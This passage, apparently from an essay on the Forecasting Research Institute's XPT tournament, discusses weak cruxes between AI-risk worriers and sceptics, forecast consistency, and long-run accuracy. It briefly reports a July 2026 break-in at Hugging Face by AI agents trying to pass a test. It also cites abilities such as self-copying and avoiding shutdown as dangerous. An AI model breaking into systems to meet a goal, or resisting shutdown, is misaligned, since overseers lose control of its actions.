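The cruxes that the 2023 collaboration found were weak. The best one for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar organisation would report by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Weak cruxes are partly unavoidable, since people who expected one question to settle most of their disagreement would already disagree less. The groups were also waiting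 for different evidence. Worried participants mostly wanted to see how alignment research went, while sceptics wanted to see whether lethal new technologies appeared or an AI actually sought power.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face gives the institute an opportunity here. The sceptics had said that theoretical arguments did little for them but that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their views. The incident is at best a partial demonstration, because the agents were trying to pass a test. Asking the same 22 people for new estimates would still show whether they respond to evidence in the way they said they would. (Both groups also named changes of mind among their peers as highly informative, so the new estimates might move other people too.)

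Readers can also check whether a forecaster's estimates are consistent without waiting to see what happens. Someone who gives nuclear war a steady 1% chance each year, independent of the years before, should put the chance over a century at 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Many people give a much lower number because they underestimate how quickly small risks add up. If a forecaster's estimates conflict, at least one must be wrong, though estimates can all be wrong and still be consistent.

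The XPT's 2030 questions cover subjects such as the arrival of advanced AI, employment in rich countries, global temperature and disease outbreaks. Once they resolve, the Forecasting Research Institute can check whether forecasters who were accurate up to 2025 were also accurate over eight years, and whether those who did well over eight years differ from the rest in their views about extinction. A strong link between accuracy in the two periods would be the first direct evidence in this group that short-run accuracy carries over to longer periods, and its absence would be a good reason to give short-run records less weight. The 2050 questions will extend the comparison to 28 years.
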